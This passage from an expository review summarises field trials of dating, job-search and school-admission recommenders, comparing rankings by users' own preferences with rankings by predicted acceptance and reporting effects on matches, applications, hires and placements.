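A trial in Houston comes closer to testing a move towards predicted acceptance. In *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) worked with an American dating app that showed each of its roughly 800,000 active users three to nine profiles a day. The company's algorithm favoured profiles that the user would like. The new algorithm also used the chance that the other person would like the user back, how often people logged in, and how many matches the user had recently had.

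The company used the new algorithm in Houston from 19 to 25 August 2020 and kept the old one in Austin and Dallas. These are the totals for the week before and the week of the trial:

| City | Profiles shown | Likes | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 27,796 → 27,337 | 11,083 → 10,091 | 704 → 890 |
| Austin | 27,580 → 27,633 | 11,440 → 11,243 | 901 → 836 |
| Dallas | 38,931 → 38,234 | 15,067 → 14,796 | 1,113 → 1,168 |

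After allowing for changes in the other two cities, Rios and colleagues estimate that Houston gained about 27 matches a day, or 27 per cent. Likes there fell by 9 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent in each of the other cities. A second trial, in Austin, also raised matches by at least 27 per cent. Like CoupLink's simulated users, real users sent fewer likes and got more matches.

People who had already liked the user accounted for 157 of the 186 additional matches. The app showed 3,942 such profiles in Houston during the trial, up from 2,929 the week before. It did not need to predict whether these people would accept, because they already had. Lehmann's team found that many likes on another app were never shown to the recipient, and the Houston algorithm seems to have gained much of its advantage by showing more of them.

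Users liked only 21 per cent of the people who had already liked them, compared with 40 per cent of the others they saw. This would be expected if people mostly approach those more desirable than themselves, since a user's admirers would then tend to be less sought-after than the user. It could also arise because men send more likes than women, so that most profiles of people who had already liked the user would be shown to women, who are choosier. Users also liked a smaller share of the people who had not yet liked them, down from 41.8 to 39.5 per cent, so the new algorithm chose somewhat less appealing people from this group too.

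The company's rules limited how much the algorithm could change whom users saw. The algorithm freely chose only 38 per cent of the profiles, and the rest had to meet requirements such as a minimum number of profiles with a certain level of attractiveness. This kind of rule keeps some sought-after people in the feed regardless of the ranking. An app without one might produce more matches and further narrow the range of people users see.

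One week is also too short to show whether the gain would last. The app could have been drawing on old likes that would soon run out. Rios and colleagues found that 49 per cent of the matches in the trial week came from likes sent during that same week, up from 38 per cent the week before, which suggests that the new algorithm was also generating new likes to replace the old ones.

The researchers had a measure of each user's desirability, the share of people who liked the user's profile after seeing it. But the trial results in the article itself are counts of profiles, likes and matches, so they don't show whether people in Houston approached less sought-after partners.

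### What a match does to the next decision

Rios and colleagues found that users became choosier after an easy match, at least over a few days, which is the opposite of what we would expect if easy matches made people content with less. They used a change the app made on 17 May 2019, when it began to show users people who had liked them in the past but had since become inactive. A user who liked such a person got a match at once, and the match had no immediate effect on any other active user.

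The researchers compared 6,412 users who saw one of these inactive admirers with 8,398 similar users who could have seen one but didn't, for instance because the admirer had moved away or closed the profile. Each extra match reduced a user's chance of liking the profiles in the next session by 3.2 to 6.3 per cent.

This result is consistent with search theory, which predicts that people raise their minimum standard when their prospects improve, but also with users having less time for new conversations. The data can't separate the two explanations. In simulations, the new algorithm showed users who had recently matched more attractive profiles, to keep them sending likes. Maximising matches can therefore involve showing some users more desirable people.

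### Prices that steer users away from popular people

In *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching*, Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023) tested a ranking that discourages users from approaching people in great demand. National Taiwan University describes the test as a large randomised trial on a Taiwanese dating platform's mobile app. The new ranking spread recommendations more evenly, predicted users' behaviour more accurately and produced substantially more matched couples than the alternatives.

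An earlier working paper, *Prediction and Congestion in Two-Sided Markets* (Chen, Hsieh and Lin, 2019), explains how such a ranking works. It subtracts an imaginary price, like the one in the plan for tapple, from a man's estimated liking for each woman. The price is higher if she prefers his rivals, so the method avoids recommending anyone with whom he has "only a dim chance to match". This removes many reach options by design. More couples and more even exposure are benefits, but neither measures how much users wanted the people they were paired with.

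The gain in accuracy may mean that men were already avoiding women in great demand. The working paper tested whether subtracting the price helps predict whom men will like, using records from SweetRing, a Taiwanese service with more than three men for every woman, where a man who didn't pay could send only five likes in 12 hours. A list of ten women counted as a hit if the man had liked at least one of them. Including the price slightly raised the hit rate of one prediction method and lowered that of another.

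Most of the improvement came from an earlier step that restricted the candidates to women linked to the man through past browsing. Ten women picked at random from that group produced a hit just over 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for the better of the two methods when it searched the whole site. SweetRing's records are therefore weak evidence that men were holding back.

### How popular the recommended people were

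An Israeli trial did measure the popularity of the people it recommended. Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Optimally Balancing Receiver and Recommended Users’ Importance in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, tried out their individually weighted ranking on Doovdevan, a dating app with about 32,000 users. The score for a candidate was

*α* × estimated liking + (1 − *α*) × predicted acceptance

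with both parts converted to a common scale. To find a user's *α*, the computer went back over the profiles that the user had viewed and looked for the weight that would have ranked the people who later replied positively nearest the top. Someone who wrote to almost everyone and seldom got an answer would tend to get a low *α*, and someone selective who usually got answers would tend to get a high one. The median in the trial was 0.35, so for most users predicted acceptance counted for more than their own taste. For most women on the app, however, their own taste was the better guide to success.

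The researchers randomly divided 398 users into two groups and sent each user three recommendations a day for three days. One group's lists used individual weights, and the other's used Xia's equally weighted harmonic mean:

| | Equal weights | Individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations seen | 320 | 356 |
| Recommendations opened | 174 (54%) | 147 (41%) |
| Messages sent to recommended people | 171 | 138 |
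| Positive replies | 1 | 8 |
| Average messages the recommended people had received in the previous 30 days | 59.5 | 32.7 |

With individual weights, the recommended people were little more than half as popular as those recommended without them, excluding inactive users. This is direct evidence of narrower exposure. Users with individual weights also opened fewer of the recommendations, but users in both groups wrote to more than nine in ten of the people whose profiles they opened. The popularity figures cover everyone recommended, so they don't show whether the people who received messages were also less popular.

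The difference in reply rates was statistically significant, but seven additional replies are little to base a conclusion on. The two groups also behaved differently outside the recommendations. Users with individual weights sent 1,945 messages in all during the week, compared with 889 in the other group. Chance differences between the groups may therefore explain part of the result. When users wrote to people who had not been recommended to them, those with individual weights got positive replies about 17 per cent of the time, and the other group about 14 per cent. Both rates were much higher than either group's rate with recommended people.

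### Whom users wrote to

Shi and Zhang (2019), in *Your Preference or Mine?*, followed the question through to the people who received messages. They worked with an American dating site that had more than a million registered users and had never offered personal recommendations. The site randomly assigned about 5,600 men and 5,200 women to one of four lists, each with 100 people and a title that said how the site had chosen them:

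- "People you might prefer" came from the profiles that the user had visited or written to;
- "People who might prefer you" came from the profiles of those who had visited or written to the user;
- a mutual list came from people with whom the user had exchanged visits and messages;
- "System Recommendation", for comparison, showed popular users in random order.

The site also gave each user a "charm" score based on demand for that person. Users who saw "People you might prefer" tended to write to the more desirable people on their list. Those who saw "People who might prefer you" sent at least as many messages, but to people slightly less desirable than the others on their list. The mutual list had a similar effect. The two lists that included the other person's preferences also led to more replies and matches than the list based only on the user's own.

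This is the clearest evidence from these trials that a list built around likely acceptance can change whom people approach, but the shift was small. Men who saw "People who might prefer you" wrote to women whose charm scores were on average about 0.08 lower than those of the women chosen from "People you might prefer", and the average score was about 8.6. The shift came mainly from how users chose within their lists, since the people they passed over were about equally desirable in all the groups.

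The change didn't carry over to people whom users found themselves. All the groups could still use the site's search tool, and over the week they sent similar numbers of messages through it, to people of similar desirability. If the lists had lowered aspirations in general, users should have aimed lower in their own searches too. One week is a short time for aspirations to change, but the result suggests that users were responding to particular opportunities rather than revising what they hoped for.

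The trial can't separate the effect of the lists from that of their titles. A user who read "People who might prefer you" saw different people and learned that those people were likely to be interested. If an app used the same ranking without saying so, users might message those people less, because they wouldn't know they had a better chance. And since each list went to only some of the site's users, the extra replies don't show what would happen if everyone received such a list and wrote to the same willing people.

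## Trials of job recommenders: a job one likes or a job one can get

Researchers running dating trials seldom ask users what they think of the people an app shows them. Researchers studying job recommenders have asked job seekers to rate the jobs recommended to them, and have followed hundreds of thousands of people through employment records to see who found work.

Bied and colleagues made the most direct comparison in two experiments with the French public employment service in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, around Lyon. Their search model implies that the best list is based on both how much a person would like each job and their chance of getting it. The experiments compared lists based on both factors with lists based on only one.

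### Two rankings with little in common

The preference list uses what job seekers tell the employment service when they register, such as the occupation they want, how far they will travel and the lowest wage they will accept. A computer scores each vacancy from 0 to 1 on ten criteria and takes a weighted average of the scores. Occupation and skills each get a third of the weight, travel a tenth and the wage about 7 per cent.

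The hiring list comes from a neural network trained on past hires. Its scores were adjusted until the vacancy each person had filled scored higher, by a set margin, than vacancies they had not filled. Bied and colleagues then used the outcomes of about 79,000 applications to convert the scores into chances that an application would succeed, which are the predicted acceptance here.

They compared the two rankings for 60,299 people looking for transport and logistics work in late 2019, when 18,873 such vacancies were open:

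| | Job with the best hiring chance | Job with the best preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Average place in the other ranking | 2,027th | 4,403rd |
| Median place in the other ranking | 381st | 3,093rd |
| Median chance that an application succeeds | 6% | 2% |
| Median preference score | 0.46 | 0.98 |

The averages overstate the conflict between preference and hiring chance for most people, because a minority of the jobs that came top of one ranking came near the bottom of the other. At the median, the job a person was most likely to get was in the top 2 per cent by stated preference, although it met less than half of the weighted criteria. The job they most preferred was only in the top 16 per cent by hiring chance. Even for the job a person was most likely to get, about 94 in 100 applications failed.

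### A mixture comes out on top

In March 2022 the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers, and 18,947 of them opened a list of ten jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each person the preference list, the hiring list or one of three mixtures. To build a mixture, they pooled the top 25 jobs from each ranking with a few others that ranked high on both. They kept the top quarter, half or three-quarters of the pool by hiring chance, sorted those jobs by preference score and showed the first ten.

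Participants rated the first two jobs out of 10. Apart from the ratings, the figures below are differences from the preference list, which drew roughly 400 clicks and fewer than 50 applications for every 10,000 jobs shown:

| List | Preference score | Chance of success (percentage points) | Average rating | Clicks per 10,000 jobs | Applications per 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | – | – | 4.17 | – | – |
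| Hiring | −0.19 | +4.6 | 4.32 | +46 | +7.3 |
| Mixture, top quarter | −0.18 | +3.9 | 4.38 | +43 | +5.3 |
| Mixture, top half | −0.16 | +3.6 | 4.41 | +64 | +6.5 |
| Mixture, top three-quarters | −0.05 | +1.5 | 4.26 | +18 | +3.8 |

Job seekers gave higher ratings to jobs picked for their chance of being hired than to jobs that matched their own stated criteria, and they rated a mixture of the two highest. This is some evidence against the idea that recommenders favouring likely acceptance steer people away from what they want. But the best mixture beat the list based on stated criteria by only a quarter of a point, and its lead over the list based on hiring chance could be random. The differences in applications are too uncertain to rank the lists, and the whole experiment led to three hires.

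The best mixture was also closer to the hiring list than its name suggests. Since the two rankings had so few top jobs in common, the pool would usually have held about 50 jobs, and the top half by hiring chance would have been roughly the hiring model's top 25. In effect, this mixture shortlisted jobs by hiring chance and then chose among them by the stated criteria. The three-quarters mixture kept many jobs from the preference list, which then rose to the top when the pool was sorted by preference.

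Half the participants also saw stars beside the first two jobs, showing how well each job matched their criteria and how likely they were to get it. The stars lowered the average rating by about 0.28 points for the preference list and 0.22 for the hiring list, but by no more than 0.13 for any mixture. Job seekers apparently cared about both scores, and the stars showed them that each single-purpose list was weak on one.

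### Whether stated criteria measure aspiration

These ratings don't show that people are content with whatever they can get. A hire happens only if someone applies for a job and accepts it, so a model that learns from hires also learns which jobs similar people wanted. In that respect, the hiring list is more like a dating feed ranked by predicted matches than one ranked only by the other side's predicted acceptance. The model also used the text of the advertisement, soft skills and the person's search history, which the preference formula does not use.

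The preference formula is a poor measure of what people aspire to. The wage it uses is the lowest a person would accept, and no criterion can score more than 1, so a job that pays far above that minimum gains little or nothing over one that just meets it. The formula also includes diplomas, languages and driving licences, which describe what a person is qualified to do rather than what they hope to do. The employment service chose the weights, which are the same for everyone.

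Bied and colleagues estimated which weights would best fit people's actual applications, using one week of records from transport and logistics. Distance mattered about as much as occupation, although the formula gives it less than a third of the weight. Other things being equal, people were also less likely to apply for jobs that matched their experience, which the researchers had not expected. Some may have wanted to do something new, an ambition that a formula based on their experience would miss. But there could be other reasons, and only 869 people in the data applied for any job.

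A related weakness of the ratings is that the survey asked for an overall mark, so a person might mark down an attractive job because they doubt they would get it. In the combined estimates from both experiments, a fall in the chance of success from 6 to 2 per cent discouraged people from applying about as much as a drop of 0.5 to 0.8 in the preference score. The two top-ranked jobs in the transport comparison differed by about 0.5 in preference score, so a typical job seeker would have been at least as likely to apply for the one they had a better chance of getting.

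Men on the Boston and San Diego dating site, by contrast, hardly reacted to poor odds of a reply. An application usually takes more work than a first email, and search theory predicts that people will be more cautious when each attempt takes more effort. However, a low predicted chance can also suggest that a job doesn't suit the person, and assigning whole lists at random can't fully separate the effect of poor odds from that of poor fit.

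### The second French experiment

In June 2023, 30,973 of the 150,000 people invited took part in a second experiment. Bied and colleagues kept the preference and hiring lists and added four more. The application list ranked jobs by how likely the person was to apply for them. The combined list ranked jobs by how likely the person was to be hired, using a model that also included the application score and the stated criteria. The third new list mixed the combined and preference rankings. The fourth used a different technique to predict hires, to check whether the results depended on the neural network.

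| List | Average rating | Extra clicks per 10,000 jobs | Applications per 10,000 jobs | Approximate hires | Estimated value, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 4.94 | – | 31 | 1 from 21,000 jobs | 24% |
| Hiring | 5.24 | +75 | 40 | 1 from 21,000 | 63% |
| Hiring, other technique | 5.34 | +100 | 53 | 3 from 21,000 | 61% |
| Combined | 5.58 | +117 | 60 | 4 from 83,000 | 91% |
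| Combined, mixed with preference | 5.52 | +114 | 53 | 13 from 83,000 | 73% |
| Application | 5.74 | +128 | 69 | 10 from 83,000 | 83% |

The hiring list again got higher ratings than the preference list, but this time the application list, which isn't based on predictions of what employers will do, was rated highest. Mixing more of the stated criteria into the combined list didn't help. Those criteria added little once the researchers had a better guide to what people would pursue.

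The last column of the table compares each list with the best one possible under the search model. The researchers used half the participants to estimate the chance that a person would apply for a job and the chance that the application would succeed. They put both into the model's formula for expected surplus and applied it to the other half. They also found the ten available jobs that would have scored highest for each person. The combined list came closest to this optimum. People applied for slightly fewer jobs from it than from the application list, but their estimated chance of success was higher (1.9 per cent against 1.4 per cent).

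The estimates of who would apply rest on 1,752 applications, but the estimates of who would be hired rest on very little data. The published rates imply about 32 hires from 309,730 jobs shown, only one of them from the preference list. By the researchers' estimates, the combined list should have produced about ten hires, but it produced about four, the same rate as the preference list. We can therefore be fairly confident about which lists people liked and used, but not about which was best at getting them work.

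Every participant in both experiments received a list. Without a control group, the experiments can't show whether any of the lists helped people find work, or whether people would have found the same jobs alone. The hiring list led people beyond their stated criteria, but the researchers didn't measure whether each person's applications became more varied overall. They measured job quality through the ratings and the preference score, and didn't compare the pay of the jobs people applied for or got.

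### Sending people to firms that are hiring

A much larger French trial did have a control group, of 267,000 people. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) studied La Bonne Boîte, a public website that predicts which firms are about to hire, whether or not they have advertised. In late 2019 the employment service emailed about 534,000 other job seekers links to particular firms, chosen from nearly 40,000.

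The researchers chose the firms to maximise the expected number of people in work. Their calculation favoured firms that the website predicted would hire more, allowed for the difficulty of changing occupation, and limited how many people were sent to any one firm. It did not include how much a person would like the job, so it comes closer to recommending by acceptance alone than either of Bied's experiments.

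Over the next four months, the share of people who found a short-term job rose by 0.14 percentage points, about 1 per cent of the usual rate, which may be due to chance. The share who found any job did not change detectably. The estimate for long-term jobs was slightly negative but consistent with no effect. Since the results divide jobs by type of contract rather than pay, they can't show whether people settled for worse-paid work.

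An earlier version of the study, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search* by Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, reported a 2 per cent rise in job finding among women. The 2024 version found no clear differences between groups.

One reason for the small effect is that few people acted on the advice. In a follow-up survey, people said they had applied to about 7.3 per cent of the firms in their emails, and the researchers estimate that they would have applied to 6.2 per cent anyway. When people did apply, the choice of firm made a large difference:

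| Firm | Applications per hire |
|---|---|
| Average firm on the website | 386 |
| Recommended firm | 143 |
| Recommended, in the person's own occupation | 133 |
| Recommended, in a related occupation | 200 |
| Recommended, with above-average predicted hiring | 105 |
| Recommended, with below-average predicted hiring | 361 |

Without a recommendation, people would have been only slightly more likely to apply to firms with high predicted hiring than to others, so most seem not to have known how much their odds of being hired varied. Here a recommender could improve people's odds without requiring them to want a different kind of job, because two firms can offer the same occupation while only one is hiring.

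The emails widened people's job search by pointing them to firms that had not advertised and, in a minority of recommendations, to related occupations. Searching in related occupations took 50% more applications per hire. The researchers warn that it is worthwhile only where the new occupation has much better prospects.

The trial also tested congestion by recommending some firms to about 85 people each and others to about 41. Applications to firms in the first group were 13 per cent less likely to succeed. But those firms received only about 4 per cent more applications, which would lower the success rate by only about 4 per cent even if the number of places were fixed. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is probably due partly to chance.

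### Advice that broadens search, and advice that narrows it

In other trials, job seekers are shown occupations instead of particular employers. Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller ran an early one. In a summary published by the World Economic Forum (2016), they said they aimed to give cheap, personalised advice in a way others could easily copy. Job seekers who received the suggestions searched across more occupations and tended to get more interviews. According to What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, the effects were stronger for people who had been searching narrowly and for those out of work for more than two and a half months.

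The advice also changed what people did outside the website. In the American dating trial, by contrast, users who saw a list of likely admirers went on searching for other people much as before. Learning that your skills suit another occupation is useful in every later search, while a list of likely admirers is informative only about the people on it.

The wages of the jobs people interviewed for did not change significantly, so there is no sign that they got more interviews by aiming at worse-paid work. The estimated effect on finding a job was negative but uncertain, partly because many participants dropped out.

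A later trial gave automated suggestions to long-term unemployed people in the UK. Belot, Kircher and Muller, in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, report that these people also searched more occupations. They were more likely to find a stable job and to earn more than a set total, and the gains were statistically significant among those who had searched at least once. Both outcomes are some evidence of job quality, although a person can pass an earnings threshold by working longer rather than being better paid.

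Advice can also narrow a search. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) studied all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark in March 2019, who had to log in to an official website every week. One group saw up to three other suggested occupations that people with their background had moved into, another saw the number of vacancies in the occupations they had already chosen, and a third saw both.

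People who saw the suggestions sent 1.6 per cent less of their applications to the occupations they had chosen at the start. People who saw the vacancy counts sent 1.6 per cent more to those occupations, and applied to fewer occupations overall. Altmann and colleagues think that the counts were good news and encouraged people to stay with their first choice. Both groups still moved towards occupations with more vacancies per job seeker, by 7 to 8 per cent on average. By this measure, encouraging people about the jobs they already wanted improved their prospects about as much as persuading them to look elsewhere.

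### When the neighbours get the same advice

The Danish researchers also varied the share of job seekers who received advice in each area. It was zero in ten municipalities, about 60 per cent in 44, and about 90 per cent in the other 44. Many people look for work across municipal borders, so the researchers calculated the share for each municipality and its neighbours combined. The table shows the earnings of advised people over the following year minus those of unadvised people in the same kind of area, in Danish kroner. Average earnings were about 146,000 kroner.

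| Share of local job seekers who got advice | Suggested occupations | Vacancy counts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +12,700 | +12,400 | +11,400 |
| 50–75% | +1,200 | +3,000 | +100 |
| Over 75% | −2,000 | −700 | −900 |

Advice raised earnings by roughly 8 or 9 per cent in areas where few people got it, but had no such effect where most people did. Unadvised people did no worse in areas where advice was common, and may have done slightly better, so advice had not simply moved jobs from them to the advised. Instead, advised people competed with each other, because those with similar profiles received similar suggestions and applied for the same jobs, as in the example of the ten men whom an app sends to one woman.

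The size of the gain is less certain than its disappearance. In every municipality where anyone received advice, at least 60 per cent of job seekers were due to receive it, so the share could fall below 50 per cent only in areas bordering one of the ten municipalities where no one did. The large gains therefore come from a limited number of places. They also followed a shift of less than one percentage point in where people sent their registered applications, which seems a small change to have caused such a rise in earnings.

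Where the advice worked, hours worked rose by about as much as earnings, or slightly more. Recipients were doing more paid work, but they do not seem to have moved into jobs with higher hourly pay.

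## Trials that tell people their chances

A platform can show users the same options but tell them more about each one, such as how popular a person is, how many others have applied for a job or how likely a school is to offer a place. Because the options are the same, any change in which ones users pursue comes from what they now believe about their chances.

In search theory, people who learn their true chances aim higher if they had underrated them and lower if they had overrated them. The effect of telling people their chances therefore depends on which mistake is more common among them.

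### Popular people and the fear of silence

In *Star-Cursed Lovers*, Bojd and Yoganarasimhan (2021) studied an American app that matched people through a game. In each game, four men and four women had 90 seconds to rank the four members of the other sex. The app worked out a stable matching from these rankings, and each player could then write to their match. Next to each photo, players saw one to three stars, based on how highly earlier players had ranked that person. The records cover about 94,000 games and 24,653 players in 2014 and 2015.

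As with deferred acceptance, players had little reason to avoid ranking a popular person first. But a match committed nobody to a conversation, so a player matched with a popular person could still expect no reply. Only about one player in 18 wrote to their match, and fewer than one in ten of those messages got a reply.

Players with three stars received better rankings than players with two, but they were also better looking. To isolate the effect of the stars, Bojd and Yoganarasimhan compared each of 3,494 players with the same player at times when the app showed a different number of stars. With three stars instead of two, a player's odds of a high ranking were about 5 per cent lower. But the odds that their match would write to them roughly doubled, and the odds of a reply to their own message rose by half. The researchers concluded that players liked three-star people more but ranked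 them lower for fear that they would not respond. Someone replying to a message has less reason for that fear, because they already know the sender is interested.

The effect on rankings was small. If a player had a 50 per cent chance of making someone's top two, gaining a third star would have lowered it to 49 per cent. The drop came mainly from players who had had few successful conversations with earlier matches. Those who had had more success ranked three-star people higher. The researchers found no sign that three-star players were less responsive than two-star players after a match, so the players with less earlier success may have underrated their chances. However, popular people could still have been less responsive to them in particular.

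This was not a randomised trial, and the way the app awarded stars could have produced some of the effect. Players tended to gain a third star after a run of unusually good rankings. When their rankings returned to normal, the third star would seem to have caused the drop. This problem should affect the rankings given by all players equally, so it does not easily explain why only the less successful players avoided those with three stars.

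### Telling users that someone is busy

*Managing Congestion in a Matching Market via Demand Information Disclosure* (2022), by Nina Huang, Kevin Hong and two co-authors, reports their randomised trial on a mobile dating platform. The trial covered nearly 50,000 users in East Asia, 69 per cent of them men, according to the University of Miami's *University researchers help level the playing field of online dating* (2022).

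Some users saw how many requests each person had received in the past month. Others saw the same count with a phrase about the person's popularity, or with a phrase saying that the person was busy handling requests or had time for them. The wording changed at ten requests. The table shows how often users sent a request to the first person whose profile they opened:

| What the profile showed | Person with ten or more requests | Person with fewer than ten |
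|---|---|---|
| No count | 24.1% | 17.5% |
| Count only | 24.1% | 17.9% |
| Count and popularity phrase | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Count and "busy" or "has time" | 22.0% | 19.0% |

The count alone made no detectable difference. Telling users that popular people were busy and that others had time shifted some requests from popular people to the others. Users still opened as many profiles of popular people as before, so the message narrowed whom they approached without narrowing whom they saw.

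The share of requests that led to a match rose from about 28.5 to 30.6 per cent. An earlier paper on the trial, *Designing Demand Information Disclosure in the Presence of Capacity Constraints* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2020), reported that the phrase about being busy also led to more matches than the count alone.

The effects came mostly from men and from users who relied on their own messages to get matches. Huang told the University of Miami that average men turned away from very popular women, while highly popular men pursued them more vigorously. Many requests suggest that a woman is attractive but also that she has many alternatives. Popular men seem to have focused more on her appeal, while other men focused more on the competition.

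But the platform called people "busy" if they received as few as ten requests in a month, or one every three days. The median active user received nine, so the label covered almost half of active users. Some men may have avoided women who had plenty of time for them. The extra matches show that users had more success with the people they approached instead, but the trial didn't measure whether they liked those people as much.

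Job seekers can sometimes avoid competition without aiming lower, because two equally good vacancies may have very different numbers of applicants. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports several large experiments on an online job platform that varied whether users saw how old a vacancy was and how many people had already applied. Showing which vacancies had few or no applicants raised applications to them by 0.9 to 6.4 per cent. Applications to more crowded vacancies did not fall by as much, so job seekers applied for more jobs in total, and the quality of applications stayed similar.

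When the platform hid the age of vacancies, applications fell by 1.8 per cent overall and by 4.8 per cent for jobs with little competition. Job seekers had apparently been treating a recent posting date as a sign that applying was worthwhile. These trials show people applying to less crowded jobs rather than aiming lower, although we can't tell from applicant counts whether those jobs were as good.

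### Good news about people who already like the user

A platform can also show users who has already liked them. In 2016 a major North American dating platform gave 50,000 randomly chosen new users a free month of a feature it normally sold to subscribers, which put a heart on the profile of anyone who had already liked them. Another 50,000 new users could find this out only by liking the person first. In *So, Who Likes You?* (2022), Ravi Bapna and colleagues report that women with the feature sent 7.4 per cent more messages. Matches rose by 14.4 per cent for women and 11.5 per cent for men.

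Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, used the same trial to test whether the extra messages went to people the users would otherwise have thought out of reach. They divided men and women into thirds by how many people had written to them before the trial, then compared each user with the people who had liked them. Their estimates imply that users wrote to these admirers at the following rates:

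| Admirer's desirability | Men without the feature | Men with it | Women without the feature | Women with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than the user's | 30.0% | 31.8% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Same third | 23.1% | 26.7% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Higher than the user's | 16.8% | 22.6% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

With the feature, both men and women wrote more often to admirers who were at least as desirable as themselves. The increases for less desirable admirers could be due to chance. Yoo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used age, education and other recorded traits to estimate how likely each pair was to match. The feature raised messaging most among the pairs that seemed least likely to match. In those pairs, men wrote to about 30 per cent of their admirers, up from about 25 per cent, and women wrote to 6 per cent, up from 4 per cent.

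Accurate information led users who had expected a refusal to aim higher. The feature could hardly have lowered users' aims, because it gave them only good news. A profile without a heart might belong to someone who had never seen the user. Users wrote to people whose profiles had no heart about as often as before, but men sent them 15 per cent fewer likes, perhaps because they no longer needed to like someone to find out whether the interest was mutual.

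Messaging more desirable people did not always lead to more matches with them. The appendix to *So, Who Likes You?*, which breaks the results down by the desirability of both people, reports that among women in the least desirable third, the number of matches they initiated with men in the same third more than doubled, but the number with men in the top third did not rise. Jui Ramaprasad, one of the researchers, said in Maryland Smith Research's *Knowing “Who Likes You” Changes the Online Dating Game* (2022) that the encouragement disappeared when the gap in desirability was widest. Ramaprasad added that seeing an admirer they don't find attractive may discourage users instead.

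In the month after the free access ended, users who had been given the feature no longer received clearly more matches than the others. Some of the gain might have lasted if seeing their admirers for a month had convinced them that they were more desirable than they had thought. Matches measure that belief only indirectly, but the result fits the American list trial, in which users responded to particular opportunities and did not change their own searches.

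### Students who apply below what they could get

Education researchers say students undermatch when they apply to, and end up at, less selective or weaker schools than they could have entered. This resembles passing over a person who would have said yes. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that Black, Hispanic and low-income students in New York City are especially likely to undermatch. Better programmes, no further from home, would have admitted them if they had applied. The gaps were largest among students with the strongest applications.

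New York pupils choose among more than 900 high-school programmes and submit a ranked list, and the city assigns places by deferred acceptance. Since the 2024–25 admissions year, the city has also shown every applicant their predicted chance of acceptance to each programme: "High" for at least 99 per cent, "Low" for less than 1 per cent and "Medium" for anything between.

Chiang and colleagues worked with the city's school system to test whether a personal recommendation based on these predictions would change where pupils applied. They chose middle schools that had sent fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils to high-performing high schools, defined as those that had a graduation rate of at least 95 per cent and met set standards for college readiness and safety. In autumn 2025, parents of the treated pupils received emails listing programmes at such high schools that were within 45 minutes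 of home and where the pupil's chance was High. The lists were drawn from 15 programmes at 12 schools.

The researchers randomly assigned whole middle schools to have none, half or all of their eligible pupils treated. For each pupil in the control group, they worked out which programmes the emails would have recommended:

| Outcome | 444 treated pupils | 822 control pupils | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
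| Listed a recommended programme | 16.4% | 10.5% | 0.011 |
| Got a place in one | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.071 |

The rise in applications is fairly well supported. The rise in placements is less certain because it is based on only about 25 treated and 27 control pupils. The other treated pupils who listed a recommended programme all got into a programme they had ranked above it.

No treated pupil was rejected by a recommended programme, but only 25 applied to one. Even if such programmes rejected one applicant in 20, all 25 would be accepted more than a quarter of the time.

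These recommendations led pupils to aim higher, even though they included only schools that were almost certain to admit them. This happened because the researchers had first restricted the list to schools they considered good, and had chosen pupils whose classmates rarely went to such schools. There is no reason to expect the same effect from a dating app that ranks people by predicted acceptance without a similar test of quality.

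The emails could not help pupils choose reach options, however, because they would never include a programme with a 60 per cent chance. All applicants could look up the same predictions, so the emails contained no new facts and the trial tested the effect of drawing attention to good odds. In a survey, the most common reason families gave for ignoring a recommendation was that the programme didn't match the child's academic interests. Chiang and colleagues accept that a place in a recommended programme may not leave a pupil better off.

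### Keeping the predicted odds true

If the city had sent such recommendations to everyone eligible, many of the predictions would have become wrong. Chiang and colleagues simulated this using the lists about 72,000 applicants had submitted the year before and a larger set of 56 programmes. They assumed a given share of pupils would put one recommended programme at the top of their list, then reran the city's assignment procedure.

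When recommendations were unlimited and 20 per cent of pupils followed them, seven of the 56 programmes accepted fewer than 80 per cent of the applicants whose chance had been rated High. When 50 per cent followed them, 15 programmes fell below that level. This is another case of performative prediction. The damage was greatest for pupils with the fewest alternatives. Among pupils with only one suitable programme nearby, about half of those who applied to it got in, compared with 91 per cent of applicants who had five or more to choose from.

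The remedy was to cap the number of pupils to whom the city would recommend each programme:

1. Start by recommending every suitable programme to every eligible pupil.
2. Simulate how pupils would change their lists and who would get a place.
3. Lower the cap for any programme that accepts too small a share of applicants with a High chance.
4. Repeat until every programme meets the target.
5. Share out the permitted recommendations so that as many pupils as possible get one before anyone gets a second.

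The last step matters because many programmes are clustered in the same areas. Bronx Latin, for instance, was the only suitable school for 1,304 pupils. If the computer gives its recommendations to pupils who have other good options, those 1,304 may get nothing. The table compares the methods when 20 per cent of pupils follow a recommendation:

| Method | Pupils with a recommendation | Applicants accepted by the recommended programme | Pupils placed in one |
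|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps only | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Caps, with recommendations spread out | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

If the city capped its recommendations and spread them evenly, it would send nearly 40 per cent fewer and place more pupils in the programmes it recommended. For pupils with a single suitable programme, the acceptance rate would rise from 52 to 76 per cent.

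In the real trial, the researchers set the caps so that at least 95 per cent of applicants with a High chance would get in even if 40 per cent of pupils followed the advice. They also kept the trial small, which proved sensible. When they recalculated the caps with the next year's applications, the caps for four of the 15 programmes fell to zero, because demand had risen so much that those programmes would have missed the target even without recommendations.

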